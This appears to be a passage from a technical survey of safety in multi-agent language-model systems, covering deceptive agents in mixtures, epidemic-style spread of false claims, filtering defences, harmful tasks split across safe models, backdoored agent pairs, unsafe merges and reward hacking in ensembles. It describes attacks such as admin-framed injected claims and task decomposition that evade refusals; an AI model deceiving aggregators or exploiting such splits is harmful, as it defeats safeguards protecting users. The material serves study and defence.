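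Little of the damage in the worst case came from missing information. When the researchers removed the deceiver and its part of the passage, accuracy returned to 89.4%. An aggregator that could identify the deceiver would therefore do much better by ignoring it, even if that meant losing what only that agent had read.

### Position and aggregator size

Wolf and colleagues placed three deceivers in different parts of the mixture. They used Llama-3.1-70B as the aggregator and gave the other agents the whole passage.

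| Position of the three deceivers | Argue for a wrong answer | Also argue against the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 66.7% | 23.2% |
| Second layer, reading the honest first layer | 87.2% | 64.2% |
| Second layer, ignoring the first layer | 32.0% | 9.0% |

Deceivers in the first layer could reach the aggregator only through three honest agents that had both the passage and the right answer. Accuracy still fell to 23% in the worse case, so the honest agents must have passed on much of the deception. Good information also spread between layers, since deceivers in the second layer did less damage when they read honest answers first. Deceivers did the most damage when they were next to the aggregator and cut off from the honest agents.

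A larger aggregator gave some protection in the reading test. One deceiver of the stronger kind lowered accuracy by 26 points when the aggregator had 8 billion parameters, by 10 points with 70 billion and by 7 points with 405 billion. Size helped less when there were more deceivers. With three spread over both layers, accuracy was 23% for the smallest aggregator, 39% for the middle one and 43% for the largest. On AlpacaEval, a larger aggregator raised the win rate but hardly reduced the damage. One deceiver lowered the win rate by about 6 points with the smallest aggregator and by about 4.5 with each of the others.

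### Filtering out the deceiver

The defences that Wolf and colleagues tried do not require knowing which agent is deceptive. The simplest represents the meaning of each answer from the second layer as a list of numbers, sorts the answers into two groups by similarity and removes the smaller group. Others run the aggregator several times, leaving out some of the answers each time, and then either take a vote or group the results. The table shows how the defences performed in the worst case of each test.

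| Defence | Reading accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No deceiver | 93% | 49.2% |
| One deceiver, no defence | 44% | 37.9% |
| Remove the smaller group of answers | 82% | 50.2% |
| Leave answers out, then remove the smaller group of results | 80% | 50.1% |
| Leave answers out, then vote | 61% | – |
| Tell the aggregator how the answers group | 55% | – |

The simplest filter recovered the whole loss on AlpacaEval and about three quarters of it in the reading test. It also took little compute, because the aggregator had to run only once. Telling the aggregator about the groups was much less effective than removing the smaller group.

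Voting probably did poorly because leaving answers out doesn't exclude the deceiver often enough. Three answers can form seven sets of one, two or three, and each answer is in four of them. A deceiver that persuades the aggregator whenever it is present therefore wins the vote by four to three.

In these tests, only one of the three agents next to the aggregator was deceptive. If two of the three gave similar deceptive answers, the filter would remove the honest agent. It would also remove an honest agent that was the only one with the right answer.

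## When does an error take over a network of agents?

In a mixture of agents, answers pass forward through a few layers and then the process ends. In other systems, agents read one another's messages over repeated rounds, so an error can return to the agent that started it with apparent support from the others. Whether the error spreads or dies out depends on how readily agents adopt it, how often they drop it, and which agents read whose messages.

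### A model borrowed from epidemics

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, treat a false claim like an infection. (They are a different group from the one that attacked Krum.) Each agent is a node, and a link runs from agent j to agent i if i reads j's messages. In each round, every neighbour that holds the claim has an independent chance β of making the reader adopt it. An agent that holds the claim drops it with probability δ, the recovery rate, which covers self-correction, outside checks and forgetting. If sᵢ is the probability that agent i holds the claim, its value in the next round is

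new sᵢ = (1 − δ)sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ)(1 − Π(1 − βsⱼ))

where the product Π runs over the agents that i reads. The product is the probability that none of them passes the claim on, so one minus the product is the probability that at least one does.

While the claim is rare, a simpler formula is accurate enough:

new sᵢ ≈ (1 − δ)sᵢ + β × (sum of the sⱼ)

Suppose five agents all read each other and each has a 1% chance of holding the claim. For every agent, the neighbours' probabilities add up to 4%, four times its own. This factor of 4 is the network's spectral radius, ρ. In general, ρ is the long-run growth factor when one repeatedly replaces each agent's value with the sum of its neighbours' values. (Mathematically, it is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the matrix that records who reads whom.)

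A rare error therefore multiplies by about 1 − δ + βρ per round, and it grows if

βρ > δ

With ρ = 4 and δ = 0.5, the factor is 0.9 at β = 0.1 and 1.3 at β = 0.2. In the first case, an agent's 1% chance of holding the error shrinks to about 0.35% after ten rounds. In the second, the factor is above the threshold, but the error doesn't take over completely. It spreads until each agent has about a 31% chance of holding it, at which point recoveries balance new adoptions.

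| Five agents | Spectral radius | β above which an error grows, if δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All read each other | 4 | 0.125 |
| Star (a hub exchanges messages with four others) | 2 | 0.25 |
| One-way ring | 1 | 0.5 |
| One-way chain | 0 | none |

For the star, suppose the hub has a value of 2 and each of the four other agents has a value of 1. The hub's neighbours add up to 4, and each other agent's only neighbour is the hub, with a value of 2. Replacing each agent's value with the sum of its neighbours' values therefore doubles every value.

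The condition comes from epidemiology. *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026) credits Chakrabarti and colleagues with the equivalent rule that an epidemic dies out if β/δ is below 1/ρ. The condition assumes that every agent can recover. If one of the five agents, like the stubborn debater discussed earlier, never drops the claim, the other four settle at about 25% even at β = 0.1.

### Why a chain can fail with a spectral radius of zero

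In a one-way chain, nothing returns to an earlier agent, so an error can't keep itself going. But the threshold describes long-run behavior, so it doesn't apply to a chain that handles a task only once. In a single pass, the probability that an error in the first agent reaches the last is the product of the adoption probabilities. If the first of five agents holds the error and each later one adopts it from its predecessor with probability 0.92, the error reaches the last agent with probability 0.92⁴, or about 72%. On average, 85% of the agents end up with it.

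### Fitting the model to real agents

Xie and colleagues gave a random codeword to one of five agents and recorded which agents repeated it over five rounds, with 20 trials for each network shape. They then chose the values of β and δ that best reproduced the average spread.

| Shape | Fitted β | Fitted δ | β × spectral radius | Agents with the codeword at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0.000 | 1.34 | 100% |
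| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |
| Chain with some links back | 0.85 | 0.020 | – | 82% |
| All read each other | 0.37 | 0.025 | 1.48 | 98% |

The fitted curves follow the data closely, but the fit used two adjustable numbers to match only four averaged points per shape. The test also provides little evidence about recovery, because a codeword has no content that an agent could find to be false, and the fitted δ is close to zero everywhere. With δ that low, almost any β exceeds the threshold in a network with loops, so the experiment did not test whether errors fade below it. Xie and colleagues call the criterion a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

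In a second experiment, the researchers put a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's instructions. In five of six popular agent frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice, and in the sixth, 89% did. Several of these systems included a reviewer, but this didn't stop the spread.

In the two star-shaped frameworks, an error planted in the hub spread to all the agents, whereas one planted in an outer agent spread to 16% of them in CrewAI and 10% in LangGraph. The model also gives the hub more influence, but in a star of five agents, an error in the hub has only twice the early effect of one in an outer agent. Real hubs seem to filter what the outer agents send them, and the model doesn't include this filtering.

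The wording of the false claim could matter even more than the network. When an attacker inserted the bare claim, it corrupted the final result in 0–12% of runs in nearly every setting. Phrasing the same claim as company policy or as verified by an administrator raised this to 85–100% in five frameworks and to 32–52% in CrewAI. LangGraph, which has the same star shape as CrewAI, reached 100%. β therefore depends on the message and the implementation, and cannot be determined from a diagram of which agents communicate with each other.

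### Blocking false claims between agents

Xie and colleagues built a defence that intercepts the agents' messages without changing the network. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of confirmed claims. It lets through claims that follow from the record and sends the message back for rewriting if any claim contradicts it. The fastest mode passes on unknown claims with a warning, while the strictest checks all of them against outside evidence.

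| Defence | Final result free of the error | Usable and free of the error | Tokens per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,700 |
| Claim checking, fastest mode | 89% | 88% | 21,200 |
| Claim checking, strictest mode | 94% | 93% | 57,600 |
| AGrail, which checks whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,900 |

AGrail kept the error out of most results mainly by preventing most runs from producing anything usable. In a separate test, claim checking that detected false claims without blocking them kept only 3% of results clean, compared with 2% with no defence. The good results depend partly on a knowledge base that the researchers built for these tasks, and a real system will often lack such a reliable reference.

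In LangGraph, the strictest mode cut the fitted β from 0.42 to 0.04. βρ − δ was still positive, at 0.07, so the condition still predicted growth, yet only 4% of agents held the error at the end. At 7% growth per round, an error takes about ten rounds to double, so a short task can finish before the error spreads.

### Do more links spread errors or correct them?

If β is the same for every link, adding links raises the spectral radius and makes takeover easier. But an agent that reads ten messages may give each one less weight. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) proved in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* that if each sender has a fixed total influence, divided among its readers, the threshold doesn't depend on the number of links.

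The evidence is mixed on which assumption is right. In the codeword test, the spectral radius doubled from the star to the fully connected network, but the fitted β fell by almost half, so their product hardly changed, which looks like divided influence. Niu and colleagues found the opposite with six copies of grok-4.3 on 36 fictional questions. A neighbour adopted the error a third of the time whether the sender had two, four or five neighbours, so one error led directly to an average of 0.67, 1.33 or 1.67 new ones. When they let 12 of the questions continue, 20% of the other agents ended up with the error in the sparsest network and 33% in each of the two denser ones.

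Links also make agents more accurate, and Niu and colleagues include this benefit in the same calculation. Suppose 32 agents are each right 65% of the time, independently, and each takes a majority vote over its own answer and those it reads. To be right 90% of the time, an agent has to read 16 others. If an error produces 0.04 new errors per link, it produces 0.64 across 16 links and dies out, and the network stays below the threshold with up to 24 links per agent. At 0.08 per link, 16 links produce 1.28 new errors, so no network of these agents can both reach 90% accuracy and be safe from cascades.

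The cascade model leaves out a second benefit, which is that real agents can compare their neighbours' answers. Correct answers don't spread in the model, so one wrong neighbour among four is as persuasive as one wrong neighbour alone. In *Corrupting Ties*, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) replaced some agents' answers with biased ones in tasks such as predicting whether a patient would return to hospital. Decisions changed most in chains and rings, and less in fully connected networks and meshes, although the fully connected network has the highest spectral radius. In stars, the central agent again had more influence than the outer ones. Some models adopted the bias, but others moved away from it, which no positive β can represent.

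### One faulty agent in three kinds of organisation

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, put one faulty agent into six systems built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Average performance over four tasks fell by 23.7% in linear systems, where messages go one way, by 10.5% in flat ones, where agents talk to each other as equals, and by 5.5% in hierarchical ones. Huang and colleagues attribute the smaller drop in hierarchical systems to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of the answer. But the faulty agent was always a subordinate, such as one of two debaters before a judge. A faulty judge would probably have done far more damage, given what happened when Xie and colleagues planted errors in hubs.

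Later work produced a different ranking. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, tested faulty messages instead of faulty agents, dropping, delaying or corrupting messages in more than 29,000 runs. Flat systems still completed 53.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% for sequential systems and 3.2% for hierarchical ones. Almost all the advantage came from one stage, when an agent hands its evidence to the agent that verifies or decides. If that message was lost, flat systems succeeded about 67 percentage points more often than the others. Faults at the two earlier stages made less than one point of difference.

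The flat systems did well because the evidence had a second route to the agent that needed it. This would also explain the results for Huang and colleagues' hierarchies, in which the judge received a second version from another debater. The hierarchies in the message tests had no second route at the critical stage. A designer can therefore predict little about fault tolerance from whether a system is hierarchical, and it is more useful to ask whether the deciding agent has an independent source for each fact. Zhou and colleagues found that even a second route fails if the same fault reaches both. In a matched comparison, switching to a flat design fixed 19–27% of the failed runs, while switching to another language model fixed at most 4.5%.

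### What does "17.2 times" measure?

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and that a central orchestrator limits this to 4.4 times. A single agent failed on 53.4% of the tasks, so no system could fail even twice as often, and the 17.2 figure cannot mean 17 times as many wrong answers.

The figures come from 260 configurations of nine models, five architectures and six tests. The third column below follows from the average success rates.

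| Architecture | Success rate | Failures relative to one agent | "Trace-level" amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1 | 1 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Agents that debate | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Central orchestrator | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Orchestrator plus direct exchange | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

Kim and colleagues define trace-level amplification as the extra computation caused by coordination failures, which they estimate from the tokens in the agents' logs. They put the ratio for actual task failures at about 1.1 to 1.3. The rate of factual errors rose by only 4.6% with independent agents and fell by an average of 22.7% in the three architectures whose agents communicate.

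Even as a measure of wasted work, 17.2 is hard to interpret. The independent agents exchanged no messages, and the paper's classification of errors records no coordination failures for them. Once the analysis accounted for the other measurements, amplification did not significantly predict performance (p = 0.66). The system joined the independent agents' outputs together without a vote, so their poor results are not evidence against voting. The success rates do support a modest version of the claim. Several agents without checking did worse than one agent, and the three architectures with some checking did about as well as one.

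Kim and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models in a web-search test. With a central orchestrator, a weak orchestrator with strong sub-agents did better than a strong orchestrator with weak sub-agents in all three model families. For Anthropic's models, it also beat an all-strong team, by 42% to 32%. This fits the finding that a weak sub-agent can mislead a strong orchestrator, although this test measured task success and involved no attacker. It is less consistent with the GAIA results of Żywot and colleagues, where sub-agent size hardly mattered once the orchestrator reasoned at length.

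### Finding the weak link

A network can also fail without a faulty member, if dividing up a harmful request hides its purpose. Arora, Joel and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting*, gave harmful tasks to five multi-agent architectures and a single agent, all running on GPT-4o. (This is not the group that merged backdoored models.) The table shows the share of tasks that each system carried out in full. It omits the centralised OpenAI system because that system has no result for the web tasks and its outcomes for one other test add up to more than 100%.

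| System | Harmful code | Injected instructions | Harmful web tasks | Harmful tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 62.5% | 81.5% | 46.0% | 57.3% |
| Magentic-One, centralised | 83.7% | 92.5% | 33.6% | 29.0% |
| LangGraph, centralised | 52.8% | 75.6% | 16.8% | 19.0% |
| LangGraph, decentralised | 24.5% | 84.0% | 17.6% | 27.6% |
| Swarm, decentralised | 73.0% | 99.0% | 15.9% | 65.9% |

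No architecture was safest throughout, and the two centralised systems, LangGraph and Magentic-One, differed by 10 to 31 points. To find out why, Arora and colleagues used another model to identify from the logs which component, if any, had refused. On the tool-use tasks, LangGraph's planner stopped 79% of the requests. Magentic-One's planner stopped 3%, and its sub-agents stopped another 52%. One reason is that Magentic-One had no instruction to halt when its planner declined to make a plan, so it called the next agent.

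On the web tasks, there were no objections from any component of Magentic-One in 66% of cases, compared with 30% for LangGraph. Magentic-One gives its sub-agents one step at a time, such as opening a page or clicking a button, and a single click rarely looks harmful. LangGraph gives its sub-agents larger pieces of work, so they have a better chance of recognising the purpose. The two systems also plan and arrange their prompts differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of small steps. But Magentic-One still completed fewer of the harmful web tasks than the single agent, mainly because it refused more of them (30% against 20%).

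The weakest component changed when the researchers switched models. With the smaller Qwen3-30B, LangGraph's planner stopped 43% of the harmful tool-use requests, down from 79%, and the OpenAI system's planner stopped 6%, down from 87%. The sub-agents made up for much of this, stopping 38% and 59%, respectively. They did not do so for harmful code, where 99% of the requests in Magentic-One met no objection from any component.

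## Can a combination be less safe than its worst member?

A combined system can be less safe than its worst member. For example, the series system of five models failed on 52% of inputs, while its worst member failed on 50%. Some merges tuned only for skill scored about 16 points below their least safe parent.

A combination can be less safe than its worst member in three ways. One failure by any member may be enough to make the system fail. Someone may split a harmful task into parts that each look harmless, or the members may affect one another in a way that no test of a single member reveals.

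### When any one failure is enough

If any unsafe output makes the whole system unsafe, the members' risks add up, but only to a point. However the failures are related, the system's unsafe rate can't exceed the sum of the members' rates. For four models at 1% and one at 50%, that limit is 54%, and the system reaches it if no two models ever fail on the same input. With a hundred models at 1% each, the limit is 100% and therefore useless. (If they failed independently, the rate would be 63%.)

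A router can also be less safe than its worst member, although it uses only one model per request. Suppose two models are each unsafe on 10% of requests, but never on the same ones. A router that sends each of these requests to the model that mishandles it is unsafe on 20% of requests.

### Ability from one model, willingness from another

The sum of the rates is not an upper limit when one model's harmless output makes another model more capable of harm. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) observed that many harmful tasks combine difficult but harmless parts with easy but harmful ones. They gave the difficult parts to a strong model that refuses harmful requests, and the easy parts to a weak model that rarely refuses. The strong model received only harmless requests, so they did not have to get around its refusals.

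The four tasks were writing code with a deliberate security hole, making explicit images, writing hacking scripts, and writing tweets that would turn simulated users against a politician. As a control, the researchers also split each task but had one model do all the parts. The table gives success rates.

| Task and models | Weak model alone | Weak model, task split | Strong model alone | Both models |
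|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus | 2.0% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 42.7% |
| Insecure code, Mistral 7B and Claude 3 Opus | 24.3% | 17.0% | 0.0% | 49.7% |
| Insecure code, Llama 2 13B and Claude 3 Opus | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Hacking scripts, Mixtral 8x7B and Claude 3 Opus | 10.8% | 8.5% | 1.5% | 21.5% |
| Explicit images, everyday scenes, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DALL-E 3 | 1.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 14.0% |
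| Explicit images, unusual poses, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DALL-E 3 | 0.0% | 12.0% | 1.0% | 54.0% |

Splitting the task gave little or no help to a weak model working alone, except with the images, so most of the gain came from adding the second model. The weak model still needs some ability, as the low rate for Llama 2 13B shows. For the tweets, Mistral 7B and Claude 3 Opus did better together than either did alone in every setting.

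These pairs are less safe than their worst member when safety is measured by how often they produce a working harmful result, but not when it is measured by refusals. On the hacking scripts, the Mistral and Mixtral models answered 99% of requests, while the two larger Claude models refused at least 96%. The weak model was therefore already about as unsafe as a model can be when measured by refusals, and the pair was no worse.

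The success rates are approximate because GPT-4 judged the code and scripts, and another model wrote those tasks. Jones and colleagues point out that an attacker who can do the harmful part by hand gains nothing from a second model. The danger is greatest when the attacker wants to automate the work or can't do it alone.

### Tasks whose every part looks harmless

Newer agents can complete harmful tasks even when no member of the combination is willing to do harm. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) wrote 253 harmful tasks for agents with access to databases, file stores and messaging systems. They gave each agent either the whole task or a series of parts, six on average, and cleared its memory after each part.

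| Six agents, including GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 | Whole task | Task in parts |
|---|---|---|
| Agent refused the task or any part of it | 88.3–96.4% | 5.5–16.6% |
| Agent completed the harmful task | at most 2.8% | 42.7–68.3% |

A seventh, weaker agent refused only 24% of the whole tasks, and splitting them raised its success rate from 16% to 32%. Split tasks usually failed because the agent made a mistake, not because it refused.

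Checking each part separately would not have helped much, because three safety filters given one part at a time labelled about 97% of the parts harmless. But the researchers designed the tasks to divide cleanly, so the results don't show how many harmful tasks an attacker could divide this way.

Orchestrators such as Magentic-One's also split tasks without an attacker's help. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) describes a computer-operating model that refused when it worked alone but almost never refused when an orchestrator gave it one subtask at a time. Models can also be combined without running together. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found that training an open model on a safeguarded model's harmless answers closed about 40% of the open model's capability gap in one hazardous field.

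Suppose one agent can read customer records but can't send anything outside the company, and another can send emails outside the company but can't read the records. Neither can leak a record alone, but together they can. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that this problem arises whenever a forbidden result needs two abilities at once and each agent has only one of them.

Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is old, but it leads to a practical check. The check is to pool the abilities of all the agents, work out everything the pool makes possible, and look for forbidden results. The calculation is fast, but it requires knowing in advance which abilities lead to what, and that is hard. Of 900 recorded tasks that used several tools, 42.6% contained a step that needed at least two other steps first. Such dependencies are therefore common, though most are presumably harmless.

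### Members that are safe only on their own

In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) construct pairs of agents that are each perfectly safe alone. Each sender transmits its own number and stops. Each receiver runs a dangerous program if it receives its own number, and otherwise does nothing. Sender 1 is therefore harmless with receiver 2 but dangerous with receiver 1.

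It follows that no list of approved agents can determine which pairs are safe. If a pair were safe exactly when both agents were on the list, all four agents would have to be on it, because sender 1 is safe with receiver 2 and sender 2 is safe with receiver 1. Sender 1 and receiver 1 would then count as a safe pair, but that pair is dangerous.

The receiver has a backdoor, and it is safe alone only because nobody sends it messages. In the combination, the sender supplies the trigger. A tester who sent the receiver every possible message would find the dangerous one, but real messages are far too varied to test them all. The problem is older than AI agents. Franco and Gershenson cite a result by McCullough, who connected two secure computer systems and got an insecure one, and *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) describes how software engineers test combinations of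 settings because some faults don't appear when each setting is tested alone.

A model's behaviour can also change with its role, without any hidden trigger. Ying and colleagues found that GPT-5 fully carried out 22% of harmful tasks when it received them directly, and 61% when a more permissive model delegated them. Four of the six models they tested had higher rates when delegating to a copy of themselves than when working alone. Some of this increase may be harmless. With GPT-5 in both roles, the orchestrator passed on the harmful intent in only 2% of tasks, while the sub-agent fully carried out its instructions in 37%. The 37% includes instructions from which the orchestrator had removed the harmful part.

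### Safe parents and unsafe merges

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, prepared models that each refused most harmful requests but, when merged, gave harmful responses to as many as 85.4% of such requests. In both Llama pairs, however, the preparation raised the rate of harmful responses of one model in each pair from 1–3% to 23–26%, which a careful test could have caught.

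Without such preparation, merging aligned models seems to be much safer. In August 2026, Zhe, Tan and colleagues reported in *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* on merges from six families of aligned chat models, whose members they had fine-tuned for harmless tasks such as mathematics and coding. When they made plainly harmful requests without any attack, the rate of harmful responses was 0.0% in every family.

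The starting model matters, though. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested 120 merges on 400 harmful requests. Adding a mathematics skill to two well-aligned models, which had complied with 17% and 20% of the requests, did not make them less safe. Mistral-7B had complied with 48%, and its merges complied with 51–65%, whether the added skill was mathematics or came from an uncensored model. These merges were less safe than Mistral-7B, but not necessarily less safe than both parents.

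Good results on fixed requests also don't guarantee resistance to an attacker. When Ma and colleagues used software to search for more effective wording, compliance rose from 10–24% to 28–38% for the Qwen merges with the mathematics skill but stayed at or below 12% for the Llama ones. Qwen's base model was just as easy to attack, so the merges had inherited this weakness.

### Failures that only a group can have

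Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems. (This is not the group that added malicious models to routers and averages.) They describe three kinds of failure. The first can also occur in a single agent, though interaction may make it worse. The second appears only when members or steps are combined. The third damages something that only a group has, such as the independence of its votes. Truthful reports from several agents, for example, can together lead a group to a false conclusion.

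The table shows how many works the survey cites for each way a system can fail. Established works are those that had passed peer review or had at least ten citations.

| What goes wrong | Established works | Newer works |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable inputs become harmful in combination | 10 | 5 |
| A harmful influence spreads or persists | 11 | 8 |
| An attacker changes who talks to whom, or in what role | 7 | 7 |
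| Members collude or manipulate a group decision | 13 | 10 |
| Private information leaks between members | 11 | 4 |
| Delegation gives a member more authority than anyone intended | 10 | 9 |
| Members steer one another away from the system's goal | 4, all indirect | 3 |
| One member blocks resources that the others need | 1 | 2 |

A high count of failures doesn't mean that interaction caused them. Of the 44 works that mainly evaluate security, 21 studied failures that a single agent could also have, but only six compared the system with a single agent. Thirty-six, including some of those 21, studied relations between agents, but only 12 of them properly varied the relation they studied. One work that isolated the effect tested the fragments of a harmful prompt separately and then together. The evidence that groups of agents fail in these ways is therefore much better than the evidence that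 the same agents would have been safe apart.

### What tests of single members can guarantee

Member-by-member results do limit a system's risk if all of these conditions hold:

- The members stay separate. A merged model is a new model and needs its own tests.
- Every harmful outcome involves at least one output that the tests would count as unsafe. Split tasks violate this condition.
- The tests put each member in its actual role, with its actual tools and the kinds of messages that the other members will send it.
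- The test inputs are as difficult as those in use, including any that an attacker would choose.
- Each unsafe rate refers to a whole task. A member that is unsafe on 1% of its calls may be unsafe on up to 50% of tasks that take 50 calls each.
- The members, tools and permissions don't change after the tests.

The system's unsafe rate is then at most the sum of the members' rates. The worst member's rate is the upper limit only if the system also takes each answer from a single member and chooses that member without regard to the input, for example at random.

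If any condition fails, the developer has to test the system as a whole. Franco and Gershenson note that a system is in effect one larger agent, but the number of situations to check multiplies with each member. Five agents with a thousand possible states each have a quadrillion combinations. A monitor that reads every agent's messages could at least see all the parts of a split task. But the agents may belong to different companies, and Kothamasu and colleagues point out that an attacker can use a different account or model for each part. Because every new model creates new combinations, Jones and colleagues recommend that developers keep testing each model with others for as long as they offer it.

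## Should reward models be combined by mean or minimum?

A flawed member can do harm long before anyone uses the finished system, if the combined models are the judges that decide which answers another model learns to give. Such a judge is called a reward model. It is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single score for a whole answer. Developers train it on pairs of answers to the same request, where people (or another AI model) have marked the one they prefer. If r is the score, the predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

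P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Training adjusts the weights to make this probability high for the pairs in the data. Developers then use the scores in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers and the software keeps the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), training changes the model so that its answers score higher.

A reward model only approximates what people want, so further training can raise the score while lowering the real quality. This is called over-optimisation, or reward hacking. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements and optimised against those. The gold score at first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the original model,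 then fell, according to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026). KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ.

### How a search finds the flawed member

Suppose five reward models each score a good answer at 0.9. Four of them score a bad answer at 0, but the fifth is flawed and scores it at 10. The bad answer's mean score is 2, so it ranks above the good answer when scores are combined by mean. Its median and minimum are both 0, so it ranks below the good answer under either of those rules.

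If only one answer in a thousand fools the flawed model in this way, the flaw adds just 0.002 to the average score of ordinary answers, and a test on random answers would hardly detect it. But if no other answer scores above 2, best-of-n sampling picks a bad answer whenever the sample contains one. The chance that it does is 63% with 1,000 answers and 99% with 5,000. A mean that is harmless on ordinary answers can therefore follow the weakest-link pattern under a strong search.

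The same thing happens in reinforcement learning. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward to keep the model close to its starting point. The penalty is λ times the KL divergence between the two. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that ideal training would multiply each answer's original probability by exp(r/λ), where r is its reward, and then rescale. Suppose the bad answer starts out a thousand times less likely than the good one. With λ = 1, its 1.1-point lead in reward multiplies its odds relative to the good answer by 3, so it stays rare. With λ = 0.1, the factor is about 60,000, and the bad answer ends up 60 times as likely as the good one.

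Capping the scores at 1 would reduce the bad answer's mean to 0.2, but the flawed model's score could still determine which answer ranks higher when the means are close, which happens often in a search.

### Three rules and what they cost

With k reward models, the three common rules are

mean: R = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ) / k

minimum: R = the smallest of r₁, r₂, …, rₖ

penalised mean: R = mean − c × variance

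where the designers choose c. The bad answer's scores have a variance of 16, so it loses to the good answer if c is above about 0.07. Some versions subtract the standard deviation instead, which is 4 here.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives all three rules as limits or approximations of one expression. A formula with this property is

R = −(1/t) × log((exp(−t r₁) + … + exp(−t rₖ)) / k)

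When t is close to 0, the result is approximately the mean, and a closer approximation is the mean minus t/2 times the variance. As t grows, the result approaches the minimum. At t = 1, the bad answer scores 0.22.

Under the minimum, a bad answer wins only if every member overrates it, but one overly strict member can block a good answer. Suppose four members give a good answer 0.9 and a strict one gives it 0, while all five give a mediocre answer 0.3. The minimum picks the mediocre answer. The mean (0.72), the median (0.9) and the penalised mean with c = 0.5 (0.66) all pick the good one.

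A technical fault can lower a score just as a strict judge can. *RoPoLL* (2026) includes a test in which software fails to read a judge's output and records a zero. If this happened independently to each of three judges 10% of the time, the minimum would be zero for at least 27% of answers, while the median would be zero for about 3%.

The minimum is also noisier than the mean when no member is flawed. If five members have independent errors with the same normal distribution, the variance of the minimum's error is 45% of a single member's, and the variance of the mean's error is 20%.

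Taking the minimum also requires the models' scores to be comparable. Training on preferences fixes only the differences between scores, so a reward model fits the data equally well if all its scores for a request are 5 points lower. The minimum would then always be that model's score, and the other models would have no effect. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with a training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

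### The case for caution

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) provide the best early evidence for the cautious rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters and a language model with 1.4 billion. Most of their ensembles had five reward models of 44 million parameters, trained on the same 46,000 prompts and differing only in their random seeds. In some tests, they also flipped 25% of the preference labels to approximate the rate at which human annotators disagree.

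With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 answers, the mean, the minimum and the penalised mean all did better than a single reward model. The final gold score was up to about 30% higher with correct labels and up to about 75% higher with flipped ones. With flipped labels, however, the mean still led to over-optimisation, while the other two rules did not.

In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which substantially lowered the quality of the answers.

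Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five reward models disagreed. With flipped labels, the variance of the models' scores grew by a factor of about 2.5 during training on the mean, but by only about 20% with the penalised mean. This suggests that training on the mean favoured answers that some of the models overrated, as in the example with the score of 10.

### When all the members make the same mistake

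Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion using real preference data. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. These reward models had nearly identical accuracy on ordinary test data but often disagreed about the best answer. At the largest size, two reward models picked the same summary out of 16 only 40% of the time if they were pretrained separately, and 57% of the time if they shared pretraining.

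The table shows how often the selected answer beat an unselected answer from the same language model, as judged by a larger reward model. Each selected answer was chosen from 64 summaries or 32 dialogue replies, and each ensemble had five separately pretrained reward models.

| Rule | Summaries, smallest reward models | Summaries, largest | Dialogue, largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 68.5% | 85.3% | 77.9% |
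| Mean | 72.1% | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Median | 71.5% | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| Minimum | 72.7% | 88.3% | 79.2% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 73.1% | 89.5% | 79.7% |

Having several reward models mattered more than the rule for combining them. The cautious rules did slightly better than the mean with the smallest reward models and worse with the largest. Separate pretraining also helped. The mean won 90.0% of the comparisons on summaries when the five reward models were pretrained separately, and 87.3% when they shared their pretraining.

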